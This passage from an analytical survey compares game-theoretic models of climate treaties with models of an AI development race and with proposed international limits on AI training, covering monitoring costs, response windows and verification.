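Better science could in principle restore the deterrent. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which might serve as a warning. But such signals can miss a threshold or indicate one that isn't there, and they appear late, when stopping in time is expensive. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds helps only if it becomes narrow enough to cross the dividing line. In the experiment, reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but no group avoided catastrophe.

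### When the harm accumulates

The Magdeburg students chose only once, so no stock could build up. In *Carbon is forever*, Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018) tested the effect of persistence directly with a version of Dutta and Radner's game. In each round, four players at the University of Bologna chose emissions between 1 and 18. After every round there was a 92% chance of another, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.92. Two of the four players were "rich" and earned five times as much as the others from the same emissions.

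The experiment had three versions, in which all, half or none of the pollution carried over from one round to the next. Calzolari and colleagues adjusted the yearly damage so that a unit of emissions did the same expected lifetime damage, 33.4 tokens, in all three. The efficient emissions level was therefore 3 in every version, and the business-as-usual level was 12. The threat of reverting to business as usual could sustain the efficient level at any discount factor above 0.28.

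| Persistence (σ) | Damage per unit of stock each round | Average emissions | Share of the gap between business as usual and the efficient level that groups closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 9.4 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 39% |

The differences between these averages are not statistically significant. This agrees with the theory for proportional damage, where persistence matters only through its effect on lifetime damage. But the trends differed. Groups whose pollution never faded initially emitted about 1.9 units less than groups whose pollution vanished at once, but their emissions then rose more steeply as the stock grew and cooperation broke down. Games with full persistence lasted about nine rounds on average, so a longer game would probably have produced a worse average.

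Players could see what each member of their group emitted, and the experimenters told them in the instructions that emissions of 3 would maximise the group's earnings. The experimenters also gave a different task to the five people in each session who understood the rules least. Even so, average emissions were about three times the efficient level. Players were also far more patient than they needed to be for the threat of reversion to sustain cooperation. In the theory, cooperation is possible when players meet the patience thresholds, but this experiment suggests that exceeding them by a wide margin does not make it likely.

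Irreversible choices also seem to make cooperation harder. Calzolari and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Marco Battaglini and others in which people contributed less to a lasting public good when they could not withdraw their contributions. Lockwood and Thomas's theory of gradual cooperation would suggest this result.

### Do players remember who cheated?

The rising emissions in Bologna could reflect a Markov strategy, in which a player emits more because the stock is high, or punishment for earlier emissions. The two are hard to tell apart when pollution persists, because cheating also raises the stock.

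Other experiments have found both cooperation and Markov play. *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 finding by Battaglini and colleagues that the Markov equilibrium described play well in their game. Emanuel Vespa's experiment on a shared pool of resources, first circulated in 2013 and published in 2020, found substantial cooperation alongside behaviour that fits Markov strategies, as did a 2014 study by Vespa and Alistair Wilson. An economist who assumes only Markov strategies will therefore describe some players well but miss the cooperation of others.

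Some players respond to damage rather than to the stock or past emissions. Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017), in *Climate Change*, studied damage that arrives late or at random, as storms and droughts do. Some participants reacted to the group's emissions, but others reacted to the damage that had occurred. Players who react to damage would punish others after bad luck and overlook cheating when little damage happened to occur.

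These experiments help show which of several possible equilibria people reach, a question known as equilibrium selection. The experimenter sets the payoffs and how much weight future payoffs get, so a failure to cooperate can't be due to a hidden disagreement about climate damage. Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe the payoffs or that weight well enough to tell whether cooperation failed because of such a disagreement or because of equilibrium selection.

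For the same reason, the results can't show whether governments face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, since the experimenter chose the losses and costs that determine which it is. The stakes are also small. The Magdeburg students could not leave with less money than they brought, and the Bologna players were guaranteed €10, which is all that about a fifth of them earned. A player with no more to lose has little reason to restrain emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg list twenty related threshold experiments, nineteen of which used students. Negotiators have more experience and can talk face to face, make payments or restrict trade, but they must satisfy voters and legislatures at home.

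### Handing the problem to successors

A government may also leave office before its restraint pays off. Sherstyuk and colleagues compared games in which the same three players stayed throughout with games in which three new players took over after each stage. Each stage had a weight of 0.75 relative to the one before it. The efficient emission level was 10, the simplest Markov equilibrium was 14, and a player who ignored the future would choose 16.

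Players who stayed for the whole game often reached the efficient level of emissions and kept to it. Chains of successive players did worse, partly because those who earned nothing from later stages had little reason to care about them. But even players whose pay depended on their successors' results were more short-sighted than those who stayed, because they could not be sure that their successors would also limit emissions. Players could leave advice for their successors, which sometimes improved results but also passed on the habit of emitting too much.

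The success of the long-lived groups is weak evidence about carbon dioxide, because only 30% of the pollution in this game remained after each stage and less than 3% after three. Successors should be a bigger problem when the harm lasts longer, since more of the benefit from restraint then depends on what later governments do. Each time the United States left or rejoined the Paris Agreement, the move followed a change of president.

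## 2016–2026: whether an AI race has the same structure as emissions

In the emissions models, a country that cheats gains some income and adds a little to a harm that builds up over decades. The first formal models of an AI race instead describe a contest with one winner, who may cause a single disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out a simple version.

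### Cutting safety to win

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

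If every team chose full safety, the most capable one would still win and no disaster would happen. But each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all n teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
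|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and the amount of information they have. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so two closely matched rivals take the greatest risks.

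This result is awkward for a treaty, because a treaty needs monitoring. It depends on assuming that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. Its parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead matters. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

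They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many missiles it had and offered no proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model but are too few to test it.

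Both models describe a single round, so no team can punish another for cutting safety. They show why rivals take risks, but not whether a self-enforcing limit could stop them.

### A laggard that gives up the race

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), added time and punishment. In its model, two states decide each period whether to pay for research. Each discovery permanently adds one unit to a state's knowledge and has a fixed chance of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race. In every later period, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

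The states can agree that only the leader will do research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. The deal relies on the same reversion threat as an emissions agreement. If either state breaks the deal, both start racing again.

In one of their examples, δ is 0.95 and a state researching alone would need 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. The deal holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is too good for it to give up, and if it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing.

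Lower stakes do not make a deal easier in this example. If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would never share. The gap required for a deal also depends on the value of ordinary AI advances. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal holds. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

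In Dutta and Radner's growth model, payments could sustain a climate treaty that would otherwise fail, because the fast-growing country's cuts became more valuable over time. In an AI race, paying the laggard in money can fail because its restraint becomes less valuable to the leader as the gap between them widens. Once the laggard is no longer a threat, the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and races at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard remains able to compete.

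Stafford and Trager also found that the deal can hold even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, for instance when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm. But the deal restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. This makes it more like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than a limit on emissions. Under that treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

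### RAND's games between the United States and China

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, considers restraint on both sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger.

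Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 20 to the other, and that a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. The payoffs are as follows, with the United States listed first.

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 40 − c, 80 − c |
| **US accelerates** | 80 − c, 40 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

If c is below 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 20, it is a coordination game in which each country keeps to the baseline pace if it expects the other to, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate.

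In the repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn income from ordinary AI until it does. If that income is the same at either pace, the reversion threat deters acceleration when c is at least 20 times that chance. With c = 5, the chance can be up to 25%. A cheater benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but it bears the added danger whenever AGI arrives.

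This result assumes that a head start disappears as soon as the other country accelerates too. If the cheater kept its 75% chance until AGI arrived, it would gain 20 and lose 5, and the threat would not deter it, however unlikely AGI was in any one round. The model also assumes that acceleration affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, and that one of the two countries is certain to develop it. It therefore compares a careful race with a reckless one and leaves out the option of stopping.

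Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, disagrees with the other RAND paper about repetition. In the one-round game, both countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. Both papers find that shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

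### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an AI arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because each side could break out of it too easily. A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replies that the agreement's stability depends on how dangerous the winning system would be.

In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, the builder loses control with probability q, causing a disaster for both sides with a loss of size D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses the same amount. The expected value of building alone is therefore (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative if q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that level, neither side wants to build if the other holds back.

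If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line for q is 10%. One reader objected that winning might be as good as a disaster is bad, which would raise the line to 50%. The harm from losing the race does not affect the line, but it affects how much each side must trust the other. At q = 12%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will too. At q = 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. The essay calls verification and assurance the hard part.

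The essay treats building as a single step with a known risk. A state might instead find a smaller step that brings a decisive lead with a 5% risk of disaster, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma in the example. As with Barrett's uncertain tipping points, the threat of catastrophe does little to deter states when each step adds only slightly to the risk.

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that climate change eventually becomes a coordination game because its damage accumulates visibly over many rounds, but that the AI race stays a prisoner's dilemma because the first state to reach AGI may win permanently. The climate half of this argument is too optimistic, because in Dutta and Radner's model accumulated damage does not change countries' incentives. The post also concedes that its conclusion about AI depends on states believing they can race and still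 control what they build.

In a paper commissioned for Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could improve strategic stability. Governments that share that view have no reason to seek a limit.

### What a limit would count

An AI agreement could limit the number of installed chips, the operations used in a single training run, the total operations used in all training, or the capability of the resulting systems. The table compares these with carbon dioxide.

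| | Who bears the harm | Who keeps the benefit | Does it fade? | Can others see it? | How many states matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Everyone | Mainly the emitter | Its warming barely fades | The global total is measurable | Many |
| Installed chips | Nobody, until someone uses them | The owner | Yes, as chips wear out or become outdated | Large data centres are visible, small ones less so | Few make advanced chips, many can buy them |
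| Operations per run | Everyone in a disaster, rivals if it creates a lead | Mainly the developer | The run ends, but the model remains | Only with access to records or hardware | Few at the frontier |
| Cumulative operations | The same, but the total is a poor guide to harm | Mainly the developers | No | Only with records of every run | Few account for most of it |
| Capability | Everyone in a disaster, rivals if it creates a lead | Mainly the leader, until others copy it | Knowledge lasts, though a lead may not | Tests miss systems that a state hides | Few now, more as costs fall |

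Installed chips are the closest match to a decaying pollutant. If a fifth of them left service each year, constant production would hold the stock at five years' worth of output. At that rate, halting production would cut the stock by about half in three years. But the harm depends on how the chips are used, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or manage a hospital's records.

The harm from training does not follow the total number of operations in the way warming follows total carbon dioxide emissions, although cumulative operations look most like carbon dioxide because the total never falls. A thousand training runs of 10²² operations add up to 10²⁵, but they do not produce the same system as one run of 10²⁵. A budget for total operations could therefore allow a dangerous run and forbid many harmless ones.

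A limit on each run addresses that problem but does not restrict the number of runs, just as a limit on the size of each power station does not restrict how many a country builds. Capability is closest to the harm, but it is the hardest of the four to define and measure.

### Why a fixed compute limit does not fix capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the operations needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months. The table shows what would happen to a limit of 10²⁵ operations per run if this trend continued.

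| Operations needed halve every | Gain in efficiency after two years | After five years | Limit that would hold capability constant after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 28-fold | 4,100-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 180-fold | 5.5 × 10²² |
| 14 months | 3-fold | 20-fold | 5.1 × 10²³ |

At the middle rate, a state that stayed at the limit for five years could by the end train a system that would have needed 180 times as many operations at the beginning. An emissions treaty would face the same problem if the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide doubled every eight months.

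The estimate is uncertain, and its data end in 2023. Progress might slow under a limit, because researchers need computing power for experiments and some improvements help only very large models. But developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training limit would not restrict.

Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on how fast efficiency was improving, including any improvements that states kept secret. Enforcement would also become harder, because a run that needs 180 times fewer operations needs far fewer chips and is easier to hide.

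### An advantage that lasts

The most important difference from emissions may be how long a cheater keeps its gain. Suppose, in a simple example that comes from none of these papers, that a country that breaches a limit gains g per period. From the next period on, it loses L per period forever because the other countries punish it.

If the gain lasts only one period, the country complies when

δL/(1 − δ) ≥ g

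If the gain lasts for ever, it is worth g/(1 − δ) in total, and the condition becomes

δL ≥ g

With g = 3 and L = 2, the first condition holds for any δ of at least 0.6. The second would require a δ of 1.5, which is impossible. Patience doesn't help in the second case because a more patient country gives more weight to both the lasting gain and the lasting punishment.

In intermediate cases, part of the gain carries over from each period to the next. With the same g and L, the required patience is as follows.

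| Share of the gain that survives each period | Lowest δ that secures restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.98 |
| 100% | None |

In the standard emissions models, a country that cheats gains only until the others respond, but the damage lasts, and the cheater suffers its share of it. In an AI race, the cheater's advantage may last, and it harms the cheater's rivals.

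*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could widen rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. A lead would shrink if someone stole the leader's model or released a similar one for anyone to download. Nobody knows which row of the table applies.

In Stafford and Trager's model, an agreement can hold even though the winner of the race would benefit permanently, because research takes many periods to succeed. If one side breaks the deal, its rival has time to resume racing. This punishment has to begin before the advantage becomes permanent, so the time available to respond matters more than how patient the parties are.

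In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states punish a rival early, by sabotaging any AI project that threatens to give it dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Even if states could carry it out, they might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and sabotage it, much as monitoring errors could set off a trade war under a climate treaty.

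A larger punishment would also work. In the example, L would have to rise from 2 to about 3.2 at δ = 0.95. Trade restrictions might achieve that against a country that still depended on trade, but perhaps not against one whose AI had given it a decisive economic or military lead.

### Where the comparison with emissions holds

The danger of a shared catastrophe can offset a lasting gain. At δ = 0.95, the permanent gain in the example is worth 60 today and the loss from punishment is 38, which leaves the cheater 22 ahead. A 5% chance of a disaster in which the cheater would lose 440, about seven times the value of the gain, would offset that advantage. As with Barrett's climate catastrophe, the parties could not agree to cancel this loss after a breach. But the danger deters only governments that believe in it, and they may disagree about the probability and the damage.

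The small number of leading states also helps. The three-country limit in Barrett's membership game is a serious obstacle to an agreement on carbon dioxide, which nearly 200 countries emit, but it would matter little for AI if only the United States and China can build the most advanced systems. With only two parties, each would also know who was responsible for any breach it detected.

Renegotiation-proof punishment, a solution from the climate literature, is poorly suited to AI even with only two countries. In a climate agreement, it lets the victim of a breach emit for a year while the cheater holds back. In an AI agreement, the victim would develop AI while the cheater paused. If the resulting lead lasted, the victim would have no reason to return to the agreement, and the cheater would have no reason to accept the punishment.

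The number of countries whose participation matters may also grow. At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million in five years. Many more governments and companies could then afford one, and an agreement between two leading states would face the same participation problem as emissions treaties.

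## 2025–2026: proposed limits on AI training and the conditions under which they hold

The race models show when rivals might prefer restraint, but not what a treaty would restrict or how long it could last. Two detailed proposals set out possible restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who believe that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

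Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, addressed the second point by calculating when two rivals would no longer find a pause like Plan A's worthwhile.

### What the proposals would limit

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. Some developers had already exceeded these limits by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

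Secret training requires chips, so the draft also limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. The draft bans research into better general training methods too, since these would let developers achieve more within the limits.

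Plan A limits capability, and does so much later. As Gan describes it, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, training takes place only in audited data centres, and each side can see the other's research.

Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before AI systems can automate AI research. After that point, a treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Plan A's pause would begin after that point.

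### Who would join

Both proposals start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up, so the two would eventually have to bring in other countries.

The MIRI draft allows only members to own large clusters or AI chip factories. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders, and it could work for a similar reason. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. All are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two.

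Getting the two founders to sign may be harder. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In Barrett's membership game, countries stay out because they can benefit from the others' restraint, but here a country might stay out because the terms would weaken its position against its rival, even if both would be safer.

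### How a breach would be found and answered

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would work inside data centres and track new chips from the factory. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

But these inspections need the consensus of an executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would therefore have to rely on its own intelligence to detect the other's violations, and respond to them on its own.

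As a last resort, a member could respond by launching cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate, though a nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed might not keep that promise.

Plan A is meant to reduce what a country would gain by breaching the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

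This punishment has an advantage over the reversion threat because nobody has to restart dangerous development to carry it out. But a government might use its kill switch when nobody has breached the agreement, either deliberately or because of a false alarm.

### How the limits would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first disable or hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Canada escaped its Kyoto target by withdrawing from the protocol, but a country that left this treaty would lose much of its AI industry if the other members could enforce the terms.

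According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project rejects a permanent pause because the pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and because a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasted.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer end. None specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. Several let a member leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, and North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

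The possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit all have drawbacks:

- **A fixed end date** is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse would use the last years to prepare for a rapid expansion. In Harstad's climate model, by contrast, countries invest too little in clean technology as a treaty nears its end.
- **A period without AI accidents** says little about the safety of more capable systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.
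- **The approval of an expert panel** might come closest to measuring the danger, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke chose this notice period so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. MIRI's longer notice period protects the remaining members against the country that leaves.

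### Two bounds on monitoring

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. They consider a 36-month pause during which each could secretly keep developing AI. Their payoffs before subtracting the cost of monitoring are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

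Gan calls these payoffs C for cooperation (2.5), T for a successful secret advance (3.2), R for a race (1.0) and S for waiting while the rival advances (0.6). Each payoff combines the value of survival, the value of controlling the technology, development costs and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that cheats faces detection at an average rate of m findings a month. If the other country learns of the breach within the response window, w months, it restarts its own programme and both receive R. Otherwise the cheater receives T. The chance of escaping detection for w months is e^(−mw), so cheating pays on average

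R + (T − R) × e^(−mw)

A country complies if this is no more than C. Rearranging gives the lower bound on monitoring:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breach is. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country ηm, where η (eta) is 27. A country accepts the agreement only if C − ηm is at least R, the payoff it would get without one. This gives the upper bound:

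m ≤ (C − R)/η

In the example the upper bound is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Some level of monitoring satisfies both bounds only if

w ≥ ξη/(C − R) = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the countries have less time than this to respond, any monitoring strong enough to deter a breach costs more than they gain from the pause.

At the lower bound, a secret advance has a 68% chance of success and a 32% chance of being detected. That risk of detection is enough to deter a government that cares only about its average payoff. But a government that doubted its rival's motives might want to keep the rival's chance of success below 10%. With a 12-month window, that would require 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

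### Why the response window shrinks

The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, less is left to copy, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

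During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore does its own research four times as fast as it would have at the start. But its copying doesn't speed up, so the time it needs to catch up falls by only about half.

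| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Cost of monitoring, as a share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 120% |

After month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, even though the gap between the countries is the same as on the first day. The growing stock in this model is installed chips, which do no damage while the countries comply but make a breach faster.

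Ending the pause earlier, by about month 26, would avoid the problem. A cheater has to catch up before the scheduled restart, which takes about 6.9 months from month 18.9, so a breach after that month would come too late to overtake the leader. The cheater would still narrow the gap, but Gan's payoffs do not include that smaller gain.

### What moves the date

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The second column gives the catch-up time that the agreement requires, or the equivalent window when the rivals are equal.

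| Change to the example | Time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 | Never |
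| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 because the scheduled restart then comes before a cheater could catch up. If it costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin, because the countries would need 13.8 months to respond and have only 12.

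A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research instead of copying. Even if it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause could start only if monitoring were cheaper. If the rivals are also equal in capability, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats, and the result depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive.

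Plan A's open research could push the United States and China towards this case. It would reassure each side about what the other was doing, but it would also help the follower catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. It doesn't change the payoff from cheating, so cheating becomes less tempting by comparison. Gan's simulations suggest that matched research would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the assumed 10% risk extends the agreement by 6.6 months.

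### An agreement that cannot start straight away

Every result so far assumes that a country would restart its programme if it caught the other cheating. Restarting regains a share of control over the technology but costs money and adds to the danger. In the main example, the regained control is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8.

The result changes if a race is much more dangerous. In the scenario on which Gan bases the physical model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The regained control is then worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs alone, so the leader would rather keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

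Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. At the original monitoring cost, this threat can enforce the agreement until month 10.4. The countries would therefore have to keep the pause for the first six months without it.

A less dangerous scenario does not help much. If a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat of punishment is credible from the start, but countries gain less by avoiding the race. The pause holds only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, shared danger makes an agreement more valuable, but if the danger is too great, the threat of punishment is not credible.

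The benefit of a pause is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the first country to finish development can end the danger from the other's programme. In the 80% scenario, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7% if it can. If the other programme remains dangerous until its own development is complete, the risk is still 79%.

### One round of decisions

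Gan's dates are not forecasts, because the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence and the cost of monitoring is illustrative. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage.

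The game covers one review block, a single round of decisions, with no discount factor. A country that starts a secret programme cannot stop it, and a country that catches the other cheating cannot offer to resume the pause. Both countries would want to resume it because the pause is worth more to them than a race, so the renegotiation problem from the climate literature arises here too, and Gan does not solve it.

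Later rounds could also make cooperation easier, as they do for patient countries in Dutta and Radner's emissions game, but Gan's model has no equivalent of their theorem on the efficient limit. The model shows whether a pause can hold at a given date, but not whether countries would keep renewing it. Even when a pause can hold, a race is still an equilibrium.

The model also assumes that every finding is true. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach once every ten years on average, and each report ended the pause, a 36-month pause would have a 26% chance of ending by mistake.

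### What better verification would change

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that outsiders could check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training. These checks could use human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, or mechanisms built into the chips.

Such tools could make each finding cheaper, which in Gan's terms lowers η and raises the upper bound. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need physical access to chips at first, and that tamper-resistant chips will later reduce the number of inspections. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A's first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. If so, Gan's example may greatly overstate the cost.

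At a tenth of Gan's cost, the critical window would be about three weeks. By Gan's equations, the follower's window would stay above this length for nearly six years, if the pause lasted that long. The speed of the response would then matter more than the cost of monitoring. If the leader needed one month to restart, the agreement would fail about 17 months sooner.

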